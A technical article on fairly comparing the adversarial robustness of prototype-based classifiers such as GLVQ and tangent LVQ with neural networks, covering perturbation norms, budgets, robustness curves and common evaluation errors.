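# Comparing the adversarial robustness of prototype-based classifiers and neural networks fairly

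## Prototype-based classifiers, neural networks and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. A prototype-based classifier learns the positions of a finite set of labelled points, called prototypes, from training data and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. A neural network passes the input through a series of learned transformations and uses the result to choose a label. The boundaries between its labels generally have no simple description. Small, deliberate changes to the input can make either kind of classifier choose the wrong label, and published comparisons disagree about which kind is more robust.

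### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount to make a classifier mislabel it. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could flip a neural network's label, and that the same change often fooled a second, independently trained network. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) lists work showing the same weakness in nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and support vector machines (classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the training data).

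Khan and colleagues write the attacker's task as a maximisation under a fixed limit on size:

max L(θ, x + η, y), over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, y its correct label, η the perturbation (the change added to x) and θ the classifier's parameters. The loss L increases as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, instead look for the smallest η that makes some wrong class score at least as high as the right one. Attacks that search for this η are called minimum-norm attacks. Their result is more informative because the size of the smallest successful perturbation determines whether the input withstands any given limit ε.

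Both formulas are incomplete without a threat model, which specifies how to measure η, how large it may be, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the classifier's parameters and gradients (the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest), while a black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs.

Four measures of the size of an attacker's change to an image are common. Suppose an image has five pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.3, darkens another by 0.4 and leaves the other three unchanged.

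| Norm | What it measures | Value for this change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of altered pixels | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 |

The limit ε is the budget, and it needs a norm and a unit. The change above is within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The unit matters because many image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the budget of 0.3 becomes 76.5.

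Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it labels correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, but for 27 of those 90, some allowed perturbation changes the label. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 63%. Dividing 63 by 90 instead of 100 would give 70% and leave out the ten images it got wrong from the start. Saralajew and colleagues avoid this by assigning an adversarial distance of zero to every image that the model already mislabels. A real attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so the robust accuracy it yields may be too high. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. It starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and never rises as the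 budget grows.

### The nearest prototype rule

The nearest prototype rule gives an input x the label of the prototype wᵢ with the smallest distance d(x, wᵢ). If d is the Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two prototypes form a flat surface halfway between them. Each prototype therefore sits in a cell with flat sides, and the decision boundary consists of the sides that separate prototypes of different classes. A class with several prototypes can have a bent or even disconnected region, so adding prototypes makes the classifier more flexible.

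One-nearest-neighbour classification, which dates from the early 1950s, is the special case in which every training point is a prototype. It needs no training, but it has to compare each new input with the whole training set, and it copies any noise in that set. For both reasons, Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues argue in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* for a small set of well-placed prototypes. Such a set can be much smaller than the training set without losing accuracy. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits (28 × 28 grey-scale pixels, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images), Voráček and Hein reached 97.3% clean accuracy with 4,000 learned prototypes, compared with 96.9% for one-nearest-neighbour.

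### How GLVQ places its prototypes

Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization (LVQ) in 1988 as a heuristic for moving prototypes. For each training input, it moves the nearest prototype closer if the two share a label and further away if they do not. A later version, LVQ2.1, moves two prototypes at once, one from the right class and one from a wrong class. In the mid-1990s, Sato and Yamada showed in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* that prototypes keep moving apart indefinitely under this rule, which harms recognition. Their method, GLVQ, derives the prototype movements from a loss function.

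For a training input x, let w⁺ be the nearest prototype of the correct class and w⁻ the nearest prototype of any other class, and let d⁺ and d⁻ be the squared Euclidean distances from x to each. GLVQ works with the relative distance

μ(x) = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

which lies between −1 and 1. It is negative when the correct prototype is nearer, so that the classifier is right about x, and positive when the classifier is wrong. If w⁺ is at distance 1 and w⁻ at distance 2, then d⁺ = 1, d⁻ = 4 and μ = −0.6. If the two prototypes changed places, μ would be +0.6. On the decision boundary it is zero.

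The training cost is the sum of f(μ(x)) over all training inputs, where f is some increasing function. Gradient descent on this cost moves the two prototypes at each step as follows, with α a small step size:

w⁺ ← w⁺ + α f′(μ) · d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁺)

w⁻ ← w⁻ − α f′(μ) · d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁻)

The correct prototype moves towards x and the wrong one moves away, as in Kohonen's rule, but the weights differ. In the example, the pull is proportional to 4 × 1 and the push to 1 × 2, so the pull is twice as strong. Under LVQ2.1, each step is proportional to the distance, so the push would be twice as strong as the pull. With sensible starting positions, most training inputs lie nearer to their own class's prototype, so GLVQ keeps the prototypes among the data, whereas LVQ2.1 drives them out.

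The choice of f determines which inputs affect learning most. Sato and Yamada used an S-shaped function whose slope peaks at μ = 0, which concentrates learning on inputs near the boundary. In their 2019 experiments, Saralajew and colleagues used f(μ) = μ.

### Matrix and tangent LVQ

Two extensions of GLVQ keep the relative distance but change how distance is measured. One is matrix LVQ, which applies a linear map Ω to both the input x and the prototype w and measures the distance between Ωx and Ωw. The usual reference is *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization* (Schneider, Biehl and Hammer, 2009). Training adjusts Ω along with the prototypes, so the map can shrink directions that don't help tell the classes apart, such as a corner pixel that is always black, and stretch directions that do.

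Tangent LVQ replaces each prototype point with an affine subspace, which consists of a point w and every point reachable from it along a few learned directions. The distance from an input x to the prototype is the distance from x to the closest point in that subspace. If one direction corresponded to slant, for example, a single prototype would cover both upright and leaning sevens. Saralajew and colleagues gave each prototype twelve such directions.

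The extra freedom improves clean accuracy. With one prototype per class on MNIST, their GLVQ model reached 83%, matrix LVQ 88% and tangent LVQ 95%. With enough prototypes to give each model roughly a million parameters, the figures rose to 95%, 93% and 97%.

### What a neural network does differently

An image network usually consists of a stack of layers that turns the image into a vector h, the embedding, and a last linear layer that computes one score per class, o = Ah + b. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by taking exp(oₖ) for each class k and dividing by the total. The predicted label is the class with the largest value. Training adjusts all the layers together, including the matrix A and the vector b, to raise the softmax value of the correct class.

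This last step is closer to a prototype rule than it looks, as Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, point out. The squared distance from x to a prototype w expands to

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, w⟩ + ‖w‖²

where ⟨x, w⟩ is the inner product. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every prototype and cannot affect which one is nearest. With one prototype per class, the rule therefore picks the class with the largest value of 2⟨x, w⟩ − ‖w‖², and that is a linear score just like the network's. GLVQ in its smallest form is, in other words, a linear classifier on raw pixels. The large difference between the families lies in the layers that come before the last one. A further difference lies in the objective: the ordinary training loss of a network depends on its scores at the training points and contains no term for how far those points lie from the boundary.

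Each step of adversarial training searches, within a chosen budget, for perturbations that increase the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Madry and colleagues trained a well-known MNIST network this way, replacing part of each batch of images with versions that had ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. The search slows training, and the added robustness usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. A prototype classifier can therefore be compared with two very different kinds of neural network, depending on whether the network was adversarially trained.

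### Why prototypes should be robust, and why they fell behind

The argument for prototypes is based on margins, and Crammer and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The sample margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The hypothesis margin is the distance the prototypes can move before the input's label changes. It equals half the difference between the input's distances to the nearest wrong-class prototype and the nearest right-class prototype, so in the example above, with distances of 2 and 1, it is 0.5. Crammer and colleagues prove that the hypothesis margin never exceeds the sample margin, and show that LVQ training amounts to enlarging the hypothesis margin.

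The sample margin of a correctly labelled input is the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that can bring it to the decision boundary. A method that enlarges margins in the input space should therefore produce robust classifiers without adversarial training. Saralajew and colleagues expected this of GLVQ when they tested it in 2019. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* later used the hypothesis margin to prove a lower bound on the size of a successful attack.

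The argument is good but has gaps. GLVQ minimises a ratio that stays the same if all the data and prototypes are multiplied by ten, although every margin then grows tenfold. A low μ means that the margin is large compared with the distances to the prototypes, but the margin need not be large compared with an attacker's budget. Voráček and Hein raise a similar objection to a loss that divides the margin by the sum of the distances, and train instead on a lower bound for the smallest successful perturbation. The argument is weaker still for matrix LVQ, because training enlarges the margin in the space that the map Ω produces. If Ω stretches some direction by a factor of ten, a change of 0.1 to the input in that direction becomes a change of 1 where the classifier measures distance.

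Whatever their robustness, prototype methods were not used much on images because their accuracy was too low. The gap is modest on MNIST, where both networks in the 2019 comparison reached 99% and the LVQ models reached 83% to 97%. It is wide on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Voráček and Hein report clean accuracies of 49.2% for their own prototype classifier, 48.6% for GLVQ and 35.7% for one-nearest-neighbour. The networks they compare were all built to allow proofs of robustness, and the best reach about 77%.

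Prototype-based classifiers lose accuracy on raw pixels because of the distance they use. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted by a few pixels, can be further apart in Euclidean distance than a dog and a cat against similar backgrounds. Even the early success of GLVQ relied on computed features. Sato and Yamada cut the error on printed Chinese characters from 0.11% with LVQ2.1 to 0.05%, using 256 orientation features computed from each character as inputs. Today, a neural network can compute the features, and the prototypes are placed in its embedding space. This recovers accuracy, but the margin is then measured in the embedding space, while the attacker perturbs the input.

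This makes a ranking hard to interpret on its own. A GLVQ model with 83% clean accuracy cannot exceed 83% robust accuracy at any perturbation budget, whereas a network with 99% clean accuracy may stay ahead at small budgets merely because it started higher. Changing the norm, using a weaker attack on one model or adversarially training the other could reverse the order again. To make "A is more robust than B" a claim that anyone could check, we must first establish which conditions have to be equal for A and B.

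## Matching the norm and the size of the perturbation

Two classifiers tested in the same norm and at the same budget face the same set of perturbations. A comparison across several norms also requires deciding which budgets count as equally severe. No general rule settles this, as a few lines of algebra show.

### Why a budget does not convert between norms

Let δ be a perturbation of an input with d values, and let m be the largest single change in it, so that ‖δ‖∞ = m. The squared ℓ2 length of δ is a sum of d squares. One of them equals m² and none exceeds it, so the sum lies between m² and d·m². Taking square roots gives

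‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when all values change by the same amount. An MNIST image has d = 784, so √d = 28. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual budgets convert as follows.

| Dataset and budget | Largest size it permits in the other norm | Size in the other norm up to which it permits everything |
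|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ2 8.4 | ℓ2 0.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ∞ 1 (black to white) | ℓ∞ 0.054 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1.74 | ℓ2 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 0.5 | ℓ∞ 0.009 (2.3/255) |

On MNIST, the ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations more than five times as long as the ℓ2 budget does, but only the ℓ2 budget allows a black pixel to be turned white, so neither budget is stricter than the other. The ℓ0 norm is even less comparable, since it doesn't limit how much an altered pixel changes. Flipping twelve pixels from black to white gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √12, or about 3.5, while an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 allows only two such flips.

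Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, extend the inequality to ℓ1 and conclude that robustness in ℓ∞ is enough to show robustness in the other norms. This is correct only if the perturbation budget is the same number in every norm. A network that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 also withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of 0.3, but that is a fifth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 1.5. To cover the usual budget this way, the network would have to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 1.5, which would let an attacker replace the whole image.

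For a linear classifier with boundary ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0, the distance from x to the boundary is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖₂ in ℓ2 and |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 distance is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the ℓ∞ distance at every input, but this factor depends on w and can be anything from 1 to √d. Suppose one linear classifier weighs all 784 pixels equally and an image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from its boundary. The ℓ∞ distance is then 3/28, or about 0.11. A second classifier depends only on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. If that pixel is black, the distance is 0.5 in both norms. On this image, the first classifier is six times as robust as the second in ℓ2, but the second is almost five times as robust as the first in ℓ∞.

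The decision boundary of a GLVQ model with many prototypes has many flat sides, each with its own factor for converting between norms, so no single conversion works even for one model. If the boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues place points around a parabolic boundary, each at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. The classifier fails on all the points at once when the ℓ2 budget reaches 1, but fails on a few at a time as the budget grows in ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

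### The 2019 comparison in three norms

Saralajew and colleagues tested eight classifiers on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Two were neural networks: a plain convolutional network with four trained layers, and the network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3. The other six were two versions each of GLVQ, matrix LVQ and tangent LVQ, one with a single prototype per class and one with several.

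The comparison used nine attacks from Foolbox, a software library, at their default settings. Five are white-box attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step along the gradient, and its sign variant (FGSM) moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries part of each step into the next. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as locally flat and steps towards the nearest part of it. The other four are black-box attacks, which use only the predicted label. Gaussian blur and salt-and-pepper noise degrade the image until the label changes. The Pointwise attack starts with salt-and-pepper noise, then resets pixels to their original values one by one as long as the label stays wrong. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier mislabels and moves it towards the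 original while keeping the label wrong.

For each image and norm, the worst case is the smallest perturbation that any of these attacks found. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, under perturbations of up to 1.5 in ℓ2, 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 12 pixels in ℓ0, and the median worst-case distance. The number after each LVQ model's name is the number of prototypes per class.

| | Plain network | Adversarially trained network | GLVQ 1 | GLVQ 128 | Matrix 1 | Matrix 49 | Tangent 1 | Tangent 10 |
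|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99 | 99 | 83 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| **ℓ2:** FGM | 73 | 96 | 63 | 76 | 7 | 15 | 71 | 81 |
| DeepFool | 70 | 94 | 53 | 73 | 26 | 27 | 73 | 81 |
| BIM | 50 | 94 | 50 | 68 | 6 | 8 | 68 | 77 |
| Gaussian blur | 99 | 98 | 83 | 68 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Pointwise | 96 | 80 | 79 | 92 | 54 | 78 | 92 | 95 |
| Boundary | 76 | 52 | 61 | 76 | 7 | 7 | 78 | 86 |
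| Worst case | 50 | 52 | 49 | 68 | 3 | 3 | 68 | 77 |
| Median distance | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| **ℓ∞:** FGSM | 7 | 96 | 11 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 26 |
| DeepFool | 1 | 95 | 7 | 21 | 27 | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| BIM | 0 | 94 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| MIM | 0 | 93 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Worst case | 0 | 93 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Median distance | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
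| **ℓ0:** Pointwise | 73 | 1 | 64 | 79 | 6 | 18 | 80 | 85 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 94 | 63 | 77 | 92 | 37 | 61 | 91 | 95 |
| Worst case | 73 | 1 | 64 | 79 | 6 | 18 | 80 | 85 |
| Median distance | 19 | 4 | 22 | 32 | 3 | 6 | 34 | 35 |

(The 68% for the larger GLVQ model under Gaussian blur is out of line with its neighbours and may be a misprint.)

Under ℓ2 attacks, Tangent LVQ with ten prototypes per class keeps 77% accuracy, compared with 52% for the adversarially trained network. Under ℓ0 attacks, it keeps 85%, compared with the network's 1%. The network does better under ℓ∞ attacks, with 93% compared with 4% for Tangent LVQ. The network's training explains much of this, since it was trained against the same ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3 used in the test, but not against ℓ2 or ℓ0 perturbations. The study included no network adversarially trained in ℓ2, so it doesn't show how Tangent LVQ's 77%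 compares with the accuracy of such a network.

MNIST also helps the network because nearly all its pixels are black or white. A network that in effect classifies each pixel as bright or dark can ignore a change of 0.3. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) rounded each pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an ordinary convolutional network. Without adversarial training, this network kept 64% accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.3 but only 3% at ℓ2 1.5. It behaves much like the one-pixel classifier above.

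The strongest ℓ2 attack differs between the models. For GLVQ and tangent LVQ, it is BIM, a gradient attack. The adversarially trained network keeps at least 94% accuracy under the gradient attacks but only 52% under the black-box Boundary attack, which suggests gradient masking. With gradient attacks alone, the study would have found the network more robust in ℓ2, by 94% to 77%. The 52% figure is not stable either. Schott and colleagues attacked the same published network at the same ℓ2 budget with more attacks and found 35% accuracy, or 37% with the Boundary attack alone.

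Saralajew and colleagues conclude that tangent LVQ, even with one prototype per class, is "on par" with the state of the art on MNIST. This is a strange description of how it compares with the adversarially trained network, because the two are not close in any norm: 68% against 52%, 3% against 93%, and 80% against 1%. "On par" can only mean that the wins and losses cancel out, which depends on how much weight each norm gets.

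A comparison with ABS (analysis by synthesis), a network that the study did not run, supports the claim better. Schott and colleagues built this classifier, which trains one generative model per class and picks the class whose model best reproduces the input. At the same three budgets, ABS had an accuracy under attack of 80% in ℓ2, 8% in ℓ∞ and 78% in ℓ0, with 99% clean accuracy. Tangent LVQ with ten prototypes looks on par, at 77%, 4% and 85%, but the one-prototype model that the claim refers to is 12 points behind ABS in ℓ2. The comparison still favors LVQ somewhat, because ABS was tested against a larger set of attacks, including one designed specifically for it.

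If the attacker can choose among the three norms, a classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its lowest score across the three. That limit is 4% for tangent LVQ, 1% for the adversarially trained network and 8% for ABS. A version of ABS that rounds pixels to black or white scored 39%, 77% and 82%, so its limit is 39%. By this standard, tangent LVQ and the adversarially trained network both fail almost completely, so it hardly matters which is more robust.

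### Why matrix LVQ failed

Matrix LVQ has the lowest worst-case scores in the table, except in ℓ0, where the adversarially trained network does worse. Changing three pixels is enough to make the one-prototype model misclassify half of the images. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of GLVQ with one prototype per class, so poor classification doesn't explain its lack of robustness.

Saralajew and colleagues give two reasons. First, as already noted, the margin after the map Ω differs from the margin in the input space. Second, training without a constraint on Ω tends to collapse many input directions and keep a few, which helps generalisation but can leave those few heavily stretched. They suggest a penalty that would keep the stretching factors of Ω similar in all directions, but they could not test it because it requires a derivative that is numerically unstable at the size of MNIST.

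The contrast with tangent LVQ supports their explanation. The distance to an affine subspace is the length of what remains after an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. Moving the input by 0.1 therefore changes the distance to any tangent prototype by at most 0.1. Tangent LVQ also discards twelve directions per prototype, but it cannot stretch the others. The two methods also differ in that each tangent prototype has its own projection, while all matrix prototypes share one Ω. Still, the bound on stretching seems the most likely source of the gap between 3% and 77%.

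More prototypes raised the robust accuracy of GLVQ and tangent LVQ in every norm. In ℓ2, going from 1 to 128 prototypes per class raised GLVQ's robust accuracy by 19 points but its clean accuracy by only 12, so the higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain in robustness. Matrix LVQ's robust accuracy stayed at 3%.

### How a single budget hides a reversal

The budgets of 12, 1.5 and 0.3 come from Schott and colleagues, who reported accuracies at these values "for completeness" and warned that a threshold can bias the result. They preferred the median distance, which needs no threshold. The 2019 table supports their view. The median ℓ∞ distance is 0.12 for the plain network and 0.19 for tangent LVQ with ten prototypes, so at a budget of 0.15 tangent LVQ would still classify more than half of the images correctly and the plain network fewer than half. At 0.3 the two look similar,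 with accuracies of 4% for tangent LVQ and 0% for the plain network.

The median is only one point on the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues proposed reporting the whole curve, which they plot using the share of errors instead of robust accuracy.

The ranking of two classifiers can change with the perturbation budget, so comparing them at a single budget can be misleading. For example, half of the test inputs might lie at distance 0.5 from classifier A's boundary and the other half at distance 3, while all of them lie at distance 1.5 from classifier B's. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on clean inputs. At a budget of 1, A's accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%. At a budget of 2, A's accuracy is still 50%, but B's is zero.

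The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse any number of times as the budget grows. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Their proof uses points on a line, with the two classes separated by a wide gap. One classifier has its threshold at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge. At the budgets concerned, each classifier can fail only on the class next to its threshold, so the spacing of the points in each class sets one classifier's robustness curve almost independently of the other's.

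The same thing happens with trained networks. Risse and colleagues evaluated five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that share one architecture and differ in training. Converted from errors to robust accuracies, their ℓ∞ results are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
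| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that published work uses for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Schott and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network leads the rounded version of ABS by 88% to 77% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but that the order would have been reversed at 0.35. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported a single budget and only five examined a wide range.

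To decide which part of the curve matters, Risse and colleagues suggest looking at the data. They measured the smallest distance between any two images with different labels. If two such images are D apart, an attacker with a budget of D/2 can move either one to the midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two images. In a sample of 10,000 MNIST images, the smallest distance was 0.88 in ℓ∞ and 3.03 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is therefore almost the largest at which perfect robust accuracy is possible, while the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is well below its limit of 0.44.

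These distances can also be used to roughly match budgets across norms. The MNIST budgets are 34% of the smallest distance in ℓ∞ and 50% in ℓ2, so the ℓ2 test is harsher by this measure, although the ℓ∞ test permits much longer perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distances are 0.27 in ℓ∞ and 3.61 in ℓ2. The budgets match much more closely there, since 8/255 is 12% of the first and 0.5 is 14% of the second. For German traffic signs, the smallest ℓ∞ distance is only 0.07, so a budget of 0.3 would be far too large. This method is limited because one unusual pair of images determines the whole scale, and because it ignores how visible a change is to a person.

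### Measuring the whole curve

A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve in one run, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for every point. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore use minimum-norm attacks for the evaluation method in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They run a pool of seven, with random restarts and variants that target particular wrong labels, and keep the smallest distance found for each image. The resulting curve, called the attack frontier, is the lowest that the pool can produce for that classifier.

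Running the entire pool takes a lot of compute, so they look for combinations that need less. They measure compute in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. Starting from an empty combination, their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack moves the curve furthest toward the frontier per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

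Their attack optimality index measures how close an attack comes to the frontier. It uses a rectangle whose height is the clean accuracy and whose width is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index is the area of the rectangle above the attack's curve divided by the area above the frontier. For example, if the rectangle's area is 1.8, with 0.8 below the frontier and 0.85 below a weaker attack's curve, that attack's index is (1.8 − 0.85)/(1.8 − 0.8) = 0.95/1.00, or 95%.

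Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations on 17 robustly trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the mean index on the 13 was 98.9% in ℓ1, 99.6% in ℓ2 and 99.6% in ℓ∞. Raising the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 added 1.1 points in ℓ1 but only 0.3 in ℓ∞. Over whole curves, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, on all 13 networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. At the usual ℓ∞ budget alone, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13, though by only 0.2 points on average.

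An index of 99% means close to the best that this pool can do, but the smallest perturbation that exists may be noticeably smaller. All the attacks in the pool are white-box and follow gradients, so they cannot be used to judge defences that obscure their gradients, a limitation the paper acknowledges. For example, gradient attacks left the adversarially trained MNIST network with an accuracy of 94% or more in ℓ2, so a pool without the Boundary attack could have produced a high index and a badly wrong curve.

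The robustness curves of two pairs of networks cross beyond the usual budget. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scores 70.3% at the budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. The second network overtakes the first at larger budgets, by enough that the area under its curve is slightly larger. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, one network scores 54.1% at 4/255 and another 45.3%. The first falls behind at larger budgets but still has a slightly larger total area. Scionis and colleagues observed no other ℓ∞ crossing of this kind.

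Rankings of many networks shift more as the budget changes. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two in ℓ∞. Some of this movement is expected, since a ranking at a budget near zero is a ranking by clean accuracy.

To rank networks without choosing an arbitrary budget ε, the paper introduces a defence optimality index, which is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under an ideal curve. The ideal curve uses, for each image, the largest distance any of the networks achieved. However, the index averages over the reversals in ranking that the curves were meant to show, and it still gives a separate ranking for each norm. The best CIFAR-10 network in ℓ∞ ranks in the bottom half in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

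Scionis and colleagues reject a new classifier at once if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an old classifier's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower a curve. This shortcut is safe only if the old classifier's curve is already accurate, since an attack outside the pool might lower that curve too. This would matter when comparing a prototype classifier with a network, because the same attack may be strong on one and weak on the other. All 30 classifiers in the paper are neural networks, so nobody has yet drawn such curves for LVQ with these tools.

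### The budget used in training

Unlike GLVQ, an adversarially trained network has a second budget, used to perturb its training images. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, at five ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10 and tested each version at all five. They tested with a 20-step gradient attack, so the true robust accuracies may be somewhat lower than those measured.

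| Training budget | Tested at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 32.4% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% | 65.6% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% | 69.3% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% | 70.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 69.8% |
| Drawn at random from a range | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% | 71.2% |

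Of the five networks trained at a fixed budget, the one trained at the test budget almost always does best. A prototype classifier with a robust accuracy of 30% at 8/255 would beat three of these networks and lose to two, though all five are "ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10". Drawing a new training budget at random each time gives the best mean accuracy, but accuracy at 8/255 is four points lower than with training at 8/255 throughout.

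Taking the best entry in each column would compare the prototype classifier with five networks, and no single network achieves that combined curve. Hou and Liu's own method raises a similar problem. Their network receives the attack's budget as an input and adjusts its features accordingly. When this input matches the true budget, the mean rises to 74.7%, with 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. But a defender seldom knows the size of an attack in advance, and a network set for clean images reaches only 11.7% at 8/255. Fixing the input at 8/255 makes the network a single classifier. Its mean is then 73.1%, still above every row in the table, and this is the figure to compare with a prototype classifier. The advantage doesn't hold on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, where a larger network of this kind with the correct input reached 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for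 ordinary adversarial training at that budget.

The norm used in training matters at least as much. The networks that Scionis and colleagues evaluated include two ResNet-18s from the same earlier work, one adversarially trained in ℓ∞ and the other in ℓ2. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, the ℓ∞-trained network has a robust accuracy of 57.4% and the ℓ2-trained network 44.0%. The ℓ2-trained network does better in the other two norms, with 77.1% against 65.3% at ℓ2 size 0.5 and 43.6% against 4.4% at ℓ1 size 12. If Saralajew and colleagues had been able to include an ℓ2-trained network in 2019, tangent LVQ's lead in ℓ2 might have shrunk or disappeared.

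### Errors of unit

Even a correctly chosen budget is wrong if the attack applies it on the wrong scale. A budget of 8/255 is meant for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the attack applies it to values between 0 and 255, the change is about a thirtieth of one grey level, and every classifier appears perfectly robust. The mistake is harder to spot when pixel values run from −1 to 1, because that range is only twice as wide as the usual one. The budget then amounts to 4/255 on the usual scale, and according to Hou and Liu's table, the network trained at 8/255 would appear to keep 66% instead of 43%.

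Normalisation causes a subtler error. Many networks first convert each pixel x to z = (x − mean)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the pixel values in the training set. A change of ε in z is a change of only s·ε in x. For CIFAR-10, s is about 0.25 in each colour channel, so an attack that changes the normalised image by 8/255 changes the original pixels by only about 2/255, and the same network would score 76%. For MNIST, s is about 0.31, so a budget of 0.3 in z is only about 0.09 in x. At that size, tangent LVQ would classify more than half of the test images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, instead of 4%.

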